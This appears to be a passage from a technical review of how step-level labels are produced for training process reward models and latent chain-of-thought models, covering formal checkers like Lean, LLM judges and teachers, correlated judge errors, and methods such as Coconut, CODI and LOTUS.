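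To find out how common this was, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge proofs without seeing their labels. It gave usable answers for 99 proofs from the unfiltered pool. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

In a second audit, Claude Opus 5 judged 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. A step was sound if it was true and adequately justified:

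| Class of first error | Judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Theorem misapplication | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Automation misuse | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The first four classes cover failures of the formalisation, and the researchers removed every proof whose first failure belonged to one of them. The last two are the largest mathematical classes and make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. Claude Opus 5 still judged 43% of the flagged steps in these two classes sound, compared with about 64% across all six classes, weighted by how common each class is. The filter therefore helped but left many apparent labelling errors. The 43% figure is based on only 60 steps, so the true rate could plausibly be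 anywhere from a third to a little over half.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these steps are correct, but their Lean lines failed for formal reasons and the second model misclassified them. Each such mistake also makes the labels wrong for any sound steps that follow it, and the average proof has 14 steps.

The auditor is a model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may overlook the mistakes they tend to make. On LeanPRM-Bench, a held-out set of 200 proofs, it labelled every step correctly in 80.3% of cases. On 26 of the proofs, all four commercial models tested were wrong. These results don't show which labels are right, because the benchmark's labels come from the same procedure. Until human experts check the disputed steps, 43% is only a rough estimate of the error rate.

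The audit suggests that each method has a label bias, because its errors are mostly of one kind. Rollouts from a strong completer tend to approve wrong steps, while LeanPRM tends to reject sound steps that are hard to formalise.

### Better results from noisy labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a verifier. It reads only the prose, reasons about it in writing, and then labels each step and the whole proof. For a proof that contains an error, the reward is

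$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,V$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong, and $V$ is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If a proof is sound but Lean rejected a step for formal reasons, a verifier that rightly approves everything has $R_i = 0$ and $V = 0$, so its reward is 0.

Even so, this verifier did better on four of five benchmarks than one trained on PRM800K with the same base model, method and number of updates. The benchmarks use different metrics, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

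| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first row is weak evidence, because LeanPRM-Bench uses the same labelling rule as the training data and probably has the same errors. The gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more convincing. Both contain hard, open-ended proofs, whereas PRM800K consists of solutions with short final answers. Noisy labels on proofs probably helped more here than human labels on short-answer solutions.

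But the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the proofs, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train another verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. The practical benefit was also small when they used the verifiers to choose among 16 proofs of each Olympiad problem. The LeanPRM verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice.

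Training on LeanPRM hardly helped on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the main reason is a difference in labelling convention. LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive checkpoints of a longer training run, the verifier flagged a step too early 158, 236 and 379 times, which fits this explanation. However, the early flags could also come from false negative labels, which would teach a verifier to reject sound steps. ProcessBench's solutions also resemble those in PRM800K, which favours the other verifier. Someone would have to read the steps that were flagged too early to find out how much each factor matters.

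### Labelling steps that are already formal

Another way to deal with the gap is to label only formal steps and hope that what a PRM learns from them carries over to prose. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a method called FoVer. Two small language models wrote formal solutions, and two programs labelled 40,000 of the steps, half as correct and half as wrong. The programs were Isabelle, another proof assistant, and Z3, a solver that looks for a way to make a set of logical statements all true.

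Suppose a step concludes C from B and "A implies B". Z3 checks whether the premises can be true while C is false. They can, when A and B are true and C is false, so the step is wrong. FoVer labels each step as if the others were correct, so the faulty apple solution would get the labels 1, 0, 1 instead of LeanPRM's 1, 0, 0.

These labels are exact, but the formal statements they apply to can be nonsense. In one example from the dataset, a model's Isabelle translation of a word problem computes Simon's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to his current age, which makes him more than 2,000 years old. Isabelle correctly labels the steps that follow from this premise. This may not matter much for a PRM that has to judge single steps.

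The PRMs' training carried over to reasoning written in prose. On ProcessBench, Kamoi and colleagues measured the chance that a PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. Training raised this from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. In best-of-7 selection on mathematics, accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points. The baselines were the same models without PRM training, so some of the gain may come from learning the task format rather than from the exactness of the labels.

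Training on formal steps can also make a PRM too strict. When a solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44, the trained Llama model lowered its score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68.

### Rewarding each tactic

A solver that writes Lean instead of prose can be trained directly on the checker's labels. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, gave every tactic in a successful proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones scored −0.1. They reduced each score by the share of sampled proofs that succeeded, applied the result to the tactic's first token, and added it to the usual reward for the whole proof.

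If a quarter of the sampled proofs succeed, the tactic part of the reward is 0.75 in a successful proof. In a failed proof, it is −0.30 before the first error and −0.35 from there on. Training therefore discourages even the valid tactics in a failed proof, and a tactic's position relative to the first error changes this part of its reward by only 0.05.

The table shows how often at least one of 64 attempts proved a theorem, for a 7-billion-parameter model. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet undergraduate mathematics:

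| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| With tactic rewards, same penalty everywhere | 58.7% | 18.1% |
| With tactic rewards, two penalties | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Tactic rewards helped on MiniF2F but not on ProofNet. Most of the gain on MiniF2F remained when all tactics in a failed proof got the same penalty, so the gain can't have come mainly from locating the error. With 32 attempts, however, the two-penalty version beat outcome rewards on both benchmarks, by 1.4 and 1.2 points. These results are modest evidence for step labels, even though the labels here have no translation errors.

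Even with a formal checker, the labels depend on how long Lean may spend on each proof. Kim and Yun allowed 15 seconds. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer to check. But limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30, perhaps because they favoured short proofs.

### Subjects that a proof checker cannot label

Within mathematics, the main limit is whether Lean's library has the concepts a proof needs. Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on algebra, number theory and several university subjects. They left geometry, combinatorics and definition-heavy university mathematics to future work. LeanPRM's theorems are mostly algebra, inequalities, number theory and existence problems, with some calculus and combinatorics. FoVer uses formal logic and grade-school mathematics. These limits should shrink as libraries grow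 and models get better at writing Lean.

Outside mathematics, a checker can handle only the parts of an argument that follow from fixed rules. Guo and colleagues suggest tax as an example, where a system could check that a particular rule, applied to a taxpayer's income and deductions, has the stated result. It could not check whether a dinner was a business expense. Most steps in a medical diagnosis, a historical argument or the interpretation of an experiment also depend on evidence and judgement, so a person or a model has to read and label them.

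## Labels written by other models

A language model can read a diagnosis or a historical argument as well as an algebraic proof, and it works much faster than an expert. It can also label a step in several ways. For the wrong step "12 − 5 = 8" in the apple problem, it could supply any of these:

| Product | Label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Incorrect" | Usually trains a PRM |
| Text | "12 − 5 = 7" | The solver imitates it |
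| Hidden state | The numbers the labelling model computes as it reads the 7 | The solver's latent step has to match them |

A model that gives verdicts is a *judge*, and one that supplies text or hidden states is a *teacher*.

### Verdicts from a prompted judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model that is given the problem and the numbered steps and asked to check each step and end with a verdict. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the check into parts. The model reviews the earlier steps, considers what the new step is for and where its numbers come from, and then verifies the calculation. Only the calculation check would reveal the mistake in "12 − 5 = 8".

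The label can be the verdict itself or a probability based on the model's next-token probabilities:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If "yes, the step is correct" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" has 0.48, the label is 0.2.

A judge model's own probability can leave out useful information. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had models with 7 to 12 billion parameters judge whole answers, then trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations. If a person could review only the 5% of answers ranked worst, the classifier's ranking caught more of the errors than the judge's own probability did, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. However, the classifier needed labelled answers for training, and it did worse when trained on one dataset and tested on another.

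Prompted judges can also be erratic. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words of the prompt could shift a judge's F1 on ProcessBench by 3 to 4 points. Some judges solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

Their mistakes often lean in one direction. She and colleagues list how often judges from 2024 found the first error in faulty ProcessBench solutions and how often they accepted correct ones:

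| Judge | GSM8K, faulty | GSM8K, correct | Omni-MATH, faulty | Omni-MATH, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 49.8% | 96.9% | 19.0% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 96.9% | 28.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8% | 96.9% | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

On hard problems, the three open models approved most of what they judged. The reasoning model o1-mini did much better, and the commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested in 2026 were about as good as o1-mini overall. Leniency is therefore less of a problem with current judges, but it still affects older datasets. The PRM that the Qwen team trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B found the first error in only 22.3% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, fewer than Qwen2.5-72B itself did.

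### Giving the judge a reference solution

A judge's task is easier if it can compare the steps with a correct solution. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) puts a reference solution and five worked examples in the prompt. For each step, the judge identifies the matching parts of the reference, explains its reasoning, names the type of any error and then gives a verdict. It would match "12 − 5 = 8" with the reference step "12 − 5 = 7" and report a numerical error. If a solution goes straight to "3 × 4 − 5 = 7", the judge has to compare that step with two reference steps. About 20% of the steps that the researchers labelled by hand needed such a comparison.

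With Llama 3 8B as the judge, SPARE's labels agreed with human labels 87.5% of the time on GSM8K and 76.2% on MATH. Rollout labels were equally accurate but took 2.3 times as many tokens. The two methods made different mistakes. Among MATH steps that match a single reference step, SPARE caught 70% of the wrong ones and accepted 84% of the correct ones, while rollouts caught 85% and accepted 67%. Rizvi and colleagues therefore suggest combining them. The test covered only 56 solutions from MATH and 30 from GSM8K.

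The PRMs trained on these labels were very lenient. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the Llama version accepted 91.6% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 6.1% of the faulty ones. The version based on Qwen2.5-3B found it in 16.0%. The labels probably aren't the only reason for the missed errors, since both base models were small and ProcessBench may contain subtler mistakes than the training solutions.

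The reference can also be wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 random GSM8K test problems. Rizvi and colleagues used clean references and did not test how much noise their method tolerates.

### Checking critiques against human labels

Another approach uses human labels to filter the judge's critiques. For ThinkPRM, Khalifa and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, and stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels. They then trained other models to write similar critiques. On ProcessBench, the resulting 14-billion-parameter PRM beat a PRM with the same base model that was trained on all 712,000 labels but did not write critiques.

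R-PRM uses many more critiques, about 289,000, from Llama 3.3 70B. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.0 for Llama itself. Further training that contrasted critiques with right verdicts against those with wrong ones raised its score to 70.4. The smaller model outperformed Llama partly because filtering the critiques against human labels had removed many of Llama's mistakes. Specialising in mathematics and averaging the results of ten critiques per step in the test also helped.

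A critique can have a matching verdict but faulty reasoning. For example, it could reject "12 − 5 = 8" because the step "should have added", and the filter would still keep the critique. Khalifa and colleagues noticed another problem, which they call *step label interference*. Once their PRM had rejected one step, it became more likely to reject the next ones.

Rizvi and colleagues object that both methods depend on human step labels, which automatic labelling is supposed to replace. In a field without such labels, a project could filter critiques by rollouts, as Khalifa and colleagues suggest, but this requires an answer key. Some researchers let a model label its own steps and learn from the result, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as closing the loop between reasoning and reward. If such a model approves "12 − 5 = 8", nothing in the loop will correct the error.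 Yang and colleagues note that feedback generally becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

### Where GSM8K-Aug comes from

GSM8K-Aug, the dataset behind much of the research on latent reasoning, has a similar problem with teacher text. For *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) needed far more examples than the roughly 7,500 in GSM8K's training set. They showed GPT-4 five random problems with solutions and asked for five new ones in the same format. After 80,000 prompts they had 400,000 problems, with steps and answers all written by GPT-4. They removed examples that had invalid formatting or steps that did not lead to the stated answer, which left 379,000. Later papers count 385,000, probably because they include the original problems.

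This filter only compares GPT-4's steps with GPT-4's own answer. Suppose GPT-4 had written the apple problem with the steps <<3\*4=12>><<12-5=8>><<8\*2=16>> and the answer 16. The example would pass, because the last equation gives the stated answer. A program could catch the bad subtraction by redoing the arithmetic, but it would miss a solution that misreads "doubles" as "adds 2" and ends with <<7+2=9>>.

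There appears to be no published audit of GSM8K-Aug. Wei and colleagues adopted it because earlier work had used it, and *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls its equations "faithful" supervision. The closest evidence is a check in *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024) of alternative solutions written by the later GPT-4-turbo. It found that 96% of the solutions to GSM8K problems and 76% of those to MATH problems were free of errors. A 4% error rate in GSM8K-Aug would mean about 15,000 faulty examples. The true rate could be higher, because the original GPT-4 was weaker and had no human-written answers to work from, or lower if it wrote easy problems. Papers that use the dataset normally test on human-written problems, so errors in GSM8K-Aug don't directly distort their scores.

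### Why an answer key is not enough

Filtering by an independent answer key would remove the examples above, but it would keep a solution that goes from 12 − 5 = 8 to 8 × 2 = 14. How many such solutions get through depends on the difficulty of the problem. Let $s$ be the chance that one attempt is fully correct, and $f$ the chance that it contains a wrong step but still reaches the right answer. The share of flawed solutions among those that pass is

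$$\frac{f}{s+f}$$

On an easy problem with $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.02$, about 2% of the solutions kept are flawed. On a hard problem where $s$ and $f are both 0.05, half of them are flawed. Sampling more attempts yields more solutions but doesn't change the flawed share. The hard case is realistic, since about half of the solutions that reached the right answer on ProcessBench's hardest problems contained a wrong step.

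Khalifa and colleagues tested a similar filter on critiques. It kept a critique if its last verdict matched whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the verdicts on earlier steps. This gave them 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 from the filter that checked every step. The PRM trained on the larger set was still clearly worse at guiding a solver's search.

### Hidden states as labels

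Deng and colleagues also used their dataset to produce labels for latent steps. They trained a teacher to write out the equations, recorded some of its hidden states as it processed the equations, and trained a second model to predict those hidden states from the problem alone. Any mistake in the equations carries over to the labels, so if the text contains an 8 where there should be a 7, the recorded hidden state reflects the 8.

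Hidden states also cause trouble when a problem has several correct solutions. In the apple problem, one can subtract first (12 − 5 = 7, then 7 × 2 = 14) or double first (24 − 10 = 14). A model that imitates text can give each version half the probability. If it must instead output a single list of numbers and is penalized for squared distance from the target, its best output is the average of the two, which may correspond to neither solution. Deng and colleagues avoided this by letting the model choose between several possible targets. In a test with GPT-2 Small, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 20.2%.

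### When judges share their mistakes

A majority vote helps with judges as it does with human annotators, provided that they don't all make the same mistakes. If three judges are each wrong with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

For $q = 0.2$, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4%. If the three judges share every mistake, it stays at 20%.

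Real models' errors are partly correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, July 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate when models solve problems. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Choosing judges from different companies therefore helps, but much of the correlation remains. Liu models the correlation by assuming that some problems are harder than others for every model. Under that assumption, three judges, each with a 20% error rate, and a correlation of 0.47 would produce a wrong majority about 18% of the time. This estimate is rough because errors in judging steps may correlate differently from errors in solving problems.

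Liu got much more out of a panel by having its members solve the problems instead of judging solutions. In this *jury*, four models from different families each solve a problem once without seeing the candidate solutions, and their most common answer wins. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer from 12 candidates by Qwen3-235B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA (science) |
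|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B scores its own solutions | 30.0% | 93.2% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Most frequent answer | 36.7% | 95.2% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Jury | 56.7% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selection | 56.7% | 98.6% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

On AIME, the jury's lead over the most frequent answer is six problems out of only 30. Its lead on OlympiadBench is better evidence because that result covers 674 problems.

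A majority vote among a jury of models works for final answers because wrong answers tend to differ. Models that get the apple problem wrong may answer 9, 13 or 16, and none of these wins a majority. Votes on steps lack this advantage because a step can only be judged correct or incorrect, so any two judges that are wrong about it give the same verdict.

The jury fails when its members share a misconception. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems and 3% of GPQA questions. In some of the GPQA cases, every model reported a quantity in the textbook's default unit when the question required another. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA. When rollouts have no answer key, a jury could therefore substitute for one more safely in mathematics than in science.

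Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConsensusBench*, extend the idea of agreement to steps. They collect correct-answer solutions from five models and have GPT-5.2 extract the intermediate results that recur, which for the apple problem might be 12 and 7. A solver earns part of its reward by reaching these results. Correct solutions contained a larger share of them than incorrect ones, by 17 to 34 percentage points depending on the model. But a solver that doubles first and computes 24 − 10 would miss the 7 and lose part of the reward, even though its solution is sound.

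### Self-preference and fluent steps

Some judges favour their own writing, but the size of this bias varies a lot between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own responses higher scores. Claude and GPT judges also tended to favour other models in their family. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias towards themselves, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant self-preference in any of the three model families it tested. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) cites evidence that judging biases get stronger in stronger reasoning models, so newer models may not be free of such problems.

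Qwen3-235B may have been so bad at choosing among its own solutions because the misunderstanding that produced a mistake also kept the model from noticing it. Self-preference is a less likely explanation, because the model had written all 12 candidates and a general preference for its own text would have raised every score.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. This suggests that judges might be lenient towards a fluent step because its wording is predictable to them, even if its arithmetic is wrong. But these studies mostly use scores for whole responses, so they provide little direct evidence about single steps.

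### Labellers weaker than the solver

The most capable models have no stronger model to label their steps. A few recent experiments are relevant to this case, although none was designed to test it.

Liu also used trained verifiers to choose among Qwen3-235B's solutions. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter PRM picked a correct answer 92.8% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM did so 93.6% of the time. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 94.6%, but all three did worse than taking the most frequent answer, which was correct 95.2% of the time. On AIME 2024, the 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 50.0%, while the two smaller verifiers each reached 33.3%.

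In the SPARE experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model labelled solutions, and a PRM of the same size was trained on the labels. Rizvi and colleagues then used this PRM to weight the votes of a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 64.6% with unweighted votes to 66.0%, but an outcome reward model reached 65.6%, so the PRM's advantage over it was about two problems out of 500. Weighted voting is also safer than letting a PRM choose alone, because the solver's votes limit the effect of a bad score.

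These results suggest that weak labellers add little when they have to find a strong solver's mistakes unaided. They can do better if the task is easier. R-PRM's teacher had human labels to correct it, and SPARE's judge had a reference solution. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) describes a third option, in which GPT-4 received a correct solution, inserted an error at a random step, such as changing "12 − 5 = 7" to "12 − 5 = 8", and finished the solution from there. GPT-4 recognised only a little over 40% of wrong solutions in the benchmark, but more than 90% of the labels made this way were accurate, because GPT-4 had inserted the errors itself. Mistakes inserted on request may be more obvious than a stronger model's own mistakes, so a PRM trained on them could still miss the errors that matter most.

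## How step labels are imposed on hidden states

A latent step, unlike a written one, has no correct value that researchers can observe. In GPT-2, the small model used in many of these experiments, a hidden state is a list of 768 numbers, and two models can encode the same 7 as completely different lists. Researchers therefore have to convert a written step such as "12 − 5 = 7" into a training signal for a hidden state, and the model's accuracy depends heavily on how they do it.

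Most of these models feed each hidden state back in place of a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that normally represents it. They do this a set number of times, often six. Each latent step depends on the one before, so the model must compute them in sequence, during training as well as in use.

### Labels that act from a distance

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which replaces written steps with latent ones in stages. With two latent steps for each written one, the apple problem would go like this:

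| Stage | What comes before the answer | Text that the loss covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three written steps | All three steps and the answer |
| 1 | 2 latent steps, then two written steps | "12 − 5 = 7", "7 × 2 = 14" and the answer |
| 2 | 4 latent steps, then one written step | "7 × 2 = 14" and the answer |
| 3 | 6 latent steps | The answer |

In stage 1, the model has to write "12 − 5 = 7" without a written 12 to copy, so training favours latent steps that encode the 12 or something equally useful. Hao and colleagues stress that the loss pushes a latent step only to help predict what follows, not to summarise the step it replaced. In stage 3, the answer is the only label left, so the model has to retain whatever it learned in earlier stages, when written steps still shaped the latent ones.

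With GPT-2, Coconut solved 34.1% of grade-school problems, compared with 42.9% for a model that used written steps. Without the earlier training stages, Coconut solved 14.4%, no better than a model with no steps (16.5%). Part of Coconut's gain came from the stages alone, since the same schedule reached 21.6% with no latent steps and 24.1% with a fixed filler token in place of each hidden state. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, Coconut scored 97.0% and written steps 77.5%, but filler tokens scored 96.6%, so feeding hidden states back hardly mattered there.

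CODI drops the stages. In this method, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, introduced, one model plays two roles. As the teacher it reads the written steps, and as the student it produces six latent steps. Both then reach the words "The answer is:", and the loss compares their hidden states at the colon, across all $M$ layers:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big\lVert h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}}\big\rVert_1$$

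This term affects only the student. Other terms train the teacher to write the steps and both roles to give the answer. The idea is that the teacher's state at the colon reflects the steps it has read, so a student that matches it must have got the same information from its latent steps. This requires that the written steps not contain the answer, so Shen and colleagues remove the last one. In the apple problem, that leaves the teacher with 12 and 7 but no 14 to copy. Keeping the last step lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%, and removing the matching loss lowered it to 24.5%. A model trained on written steps reached 44.1%.

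CODI doesn't use labels to assign intermediate results to particular latent steps. Even so, the results often appear among the five highest-scoring tokens when one multiplies the latent steps by the model's vocabulary table. On problems the model answered correctly, this method recovered the right intermediate results 97.1% of the time for problems with one intermediate result and 75.0% for problems with three. The rate might be much lower on problems the model got wrong.

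### Labels for individual latent steps

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) classes CODI as weak supervision and SIM-CoT as strong, because SIM-CoT gives every latent step its own label. During training, Wei and colleagues attach a decoder that has to write out "12 − 5 = 7" from the second latent step alone, so that step has to encode the minus sign as well as the 7. They wanted this because, when they increased Coconut's latent steps to five, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 12.5%. The latent steps had become nearly identical and decoded mostly to numbers, with the operators lost. Adding the decoder kept training stable and raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 Coconut model from 36.6% to 44.8%. Adding it to CODI raised accuracy less, by 0.6 points for GPT-2 and 3.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

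One can also give the latent step a target vector to match, known as an *oracle latent*. CoLaR, from Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think Silently, Think Fast*, builds these targets by merging the embeddings of $c$ consecutive tokens:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\sum_{j=1}^{c} e_j$$

Tan and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{c}$ because the embeddings of different tokens are largely uncorrelated. A plain average of two such vectors would have half the usual variance, putting the model's inputs on an unfamiliar scale. An extra output layer predicts a mean and a spread for the next merged embedding, and the model samples from that distribution. Since the targets come from the text, the model can train on all of them at once and learn when to stop. Tan and colleagues note that imitating written steps limits a model to the level of its teacher, so they then use reinforcement learning on final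 answers.

In June 2026, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, changed the architecture as well. Their model, LOTUS, has six blocks of 25 latent positions, one block per written step. It processes all 150 positions together, adds the resulting hidden states to the starting vectors and runs the same layers again, for six iterations. After the last one, the hidden state at position $j$ of block $i$ has to predict token $j$ of step $i$, through the output layer that the model also uses for ordinary text:

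$$L_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\log p\big(T_{i,j}\mid h_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of real tokens, since most steps are shorter than 25 tokens and the loss skips the padding. The model never writes these tokens out when it solves a problem. Fan and colleagues list these accuracies on grade-school problems:

| Training | GPT-2 | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
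|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| Written steps | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |

LOTUS is the only latent method here that still performs nearly as well as written steps at 3 billion parameters. It saves time by processing its 150 positions in parallel, which cuts the reasoning phase from 339 to 133 milliseconds. It doesn't compress the reasoning, since a typical written solution in this dataset has only about 28 tokens. The step labels account for only part of the improvement, since the same looped model reached 63.3% without them.

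### Why answer labels alone usually fail

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn what to put in its latent steps when the answer is the only label. Trained this way with six latent steps, GPT-2 solved 18.3% of grade-school problems, compared with 18.7% without latent steps and 43.1% with written steps. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern (33.8%, 33.0% and 60.2%), so GPT-2's small size does not explain the lack of improvement.

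Chen and colleagues found that the first of six latent steps received most of the gradient from the answer loss, and the other five received very little. The gradient determines how strongly the loss corrects each step. This result is surprising given that the first step is the farthest from the answer, which is why Shen and colleagues had worried about it. The first step probably receives more because all later steps depend on it, so it can influence the answer by many routes. The model then relies on the first step and makes little use of the rest.

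The other problem is that the hidden states drifted away from the region occupied by the embeddings of written steps during training, and nothing in the answer loss corrected this. The loss on held-out problems fell at first and later rose.

Replacing written steps with latent ones in stages, as Coconut does, raised accuracy to 31.2%. Adding latent steps in stages without any written ones left it at 18.7%, so the improvement came from the labels rather than the gradual schedule. The optimiser, which updates the weights, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these are out of date once a new latent step replaces text. When Chen and colleagues did not reset them between stages, accuracy reached only 24.7%.

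The looped model avoids this failure. Without step labels it scores 63.3%, far above the 38.3% for a model with no steps, perhaps because it refines all its positions together, so the answer loss doesn't have to propagate back through a chain of single vectors. Chen and colleagues' result therefore applies to latent steps that a model produces one at a time, and may not hold for every architecture.

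### Decoding a step or matching a vector

Chen and colleagues then added a label for each latent step to the staged training. In one version, the latent step had to match a fixed vector, the average embedding of the tokens in its written step. This lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 23.2%. In the other, a decoder had to recover the written step's text from the latent step, as in SIM-CoT. Accuracy rose to 34.9%, or 39.1% with two latent steps per written step.

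This is partly because averaging discards the order of tokens. "12 − 5 = 7" and "12 − 7 = 5" contain the same tokens, so they have the same average embedding. To measure how much information this loses, Chen and colleagues gave a model the exact averages for every correct step, so that it only had to predict the answer. It got only 41.2% right, even though the last step normally contains the answer.

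But a model that had to produce these vectors itself did far worse than 41.2%, so information missing from the target can't be the whole problem. Squared distance is also a poor guide for training because it treats all 768 numbers alike. A latent step can be close to its target overall but wrong in the few directions that separate a 7 from an 8. Training with a decoder instead lets the latent step encode the 7 in any way that works for the solver, as long as the decoder can distinguish it from an 8.

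In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (July 2026), Yerram, He and Choi reached a different view of averaging. Their C-MTP method averages the embeddings of two to four tokens, but trains the model to predict the tokens in each group instead of the averaged vector. When they gave the model the averages for a correct solution and asked only for the answer, it did almost as well as a model that had read the solution as text. Most of its mistakes in normal use came from predicting a wrong group and then building on it.

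The two findings are compatible, because two tokens have much less order to lose than a whole equation. Both studies also suggest that tokens make better targets than vectors. With groups of two, C-MTP reached 53.3% on grade-school problems and CoLaR 41.2%, although the methods also differ in other ways.

### Longer and wordier steps

Yerram and colleagues divide the methods into *indirect* and *direct* supervision. In indirect supervision (Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT), the latent steps are the model's own hidden states, their number is fixed, and the model has to generate them in sequence during training. In direct supervision (CoLaR and C-MTP), the text defines the latent steps, their number varies with the length of the solution, and training processes them in parallel. They estimate that one training step takes about half as long with C-MTP as with CODI.

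They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on increasingly long solutions. The lengths below are the average number of tokens that the written-step model produced. CoLaR and C-MTP merge two tokens at a time, and the last two CODI figures are the best of three settings:

| Training solutions | Length | Written steps | CODI | SIM-CoT | CoLaR | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 27 | 61.9% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 41.2% | 53.3% |
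| One sentence per step | 70 | 53.7% | 47.8% | 44.4% | 23.5% | 43.5% |
| Model-written solutions | 174 | 44.0% | 28.4% | – | – | 35.2% |
| MATH problems | 350 | 23.8% | 9.9% | – | 4.4% | 7.4% |

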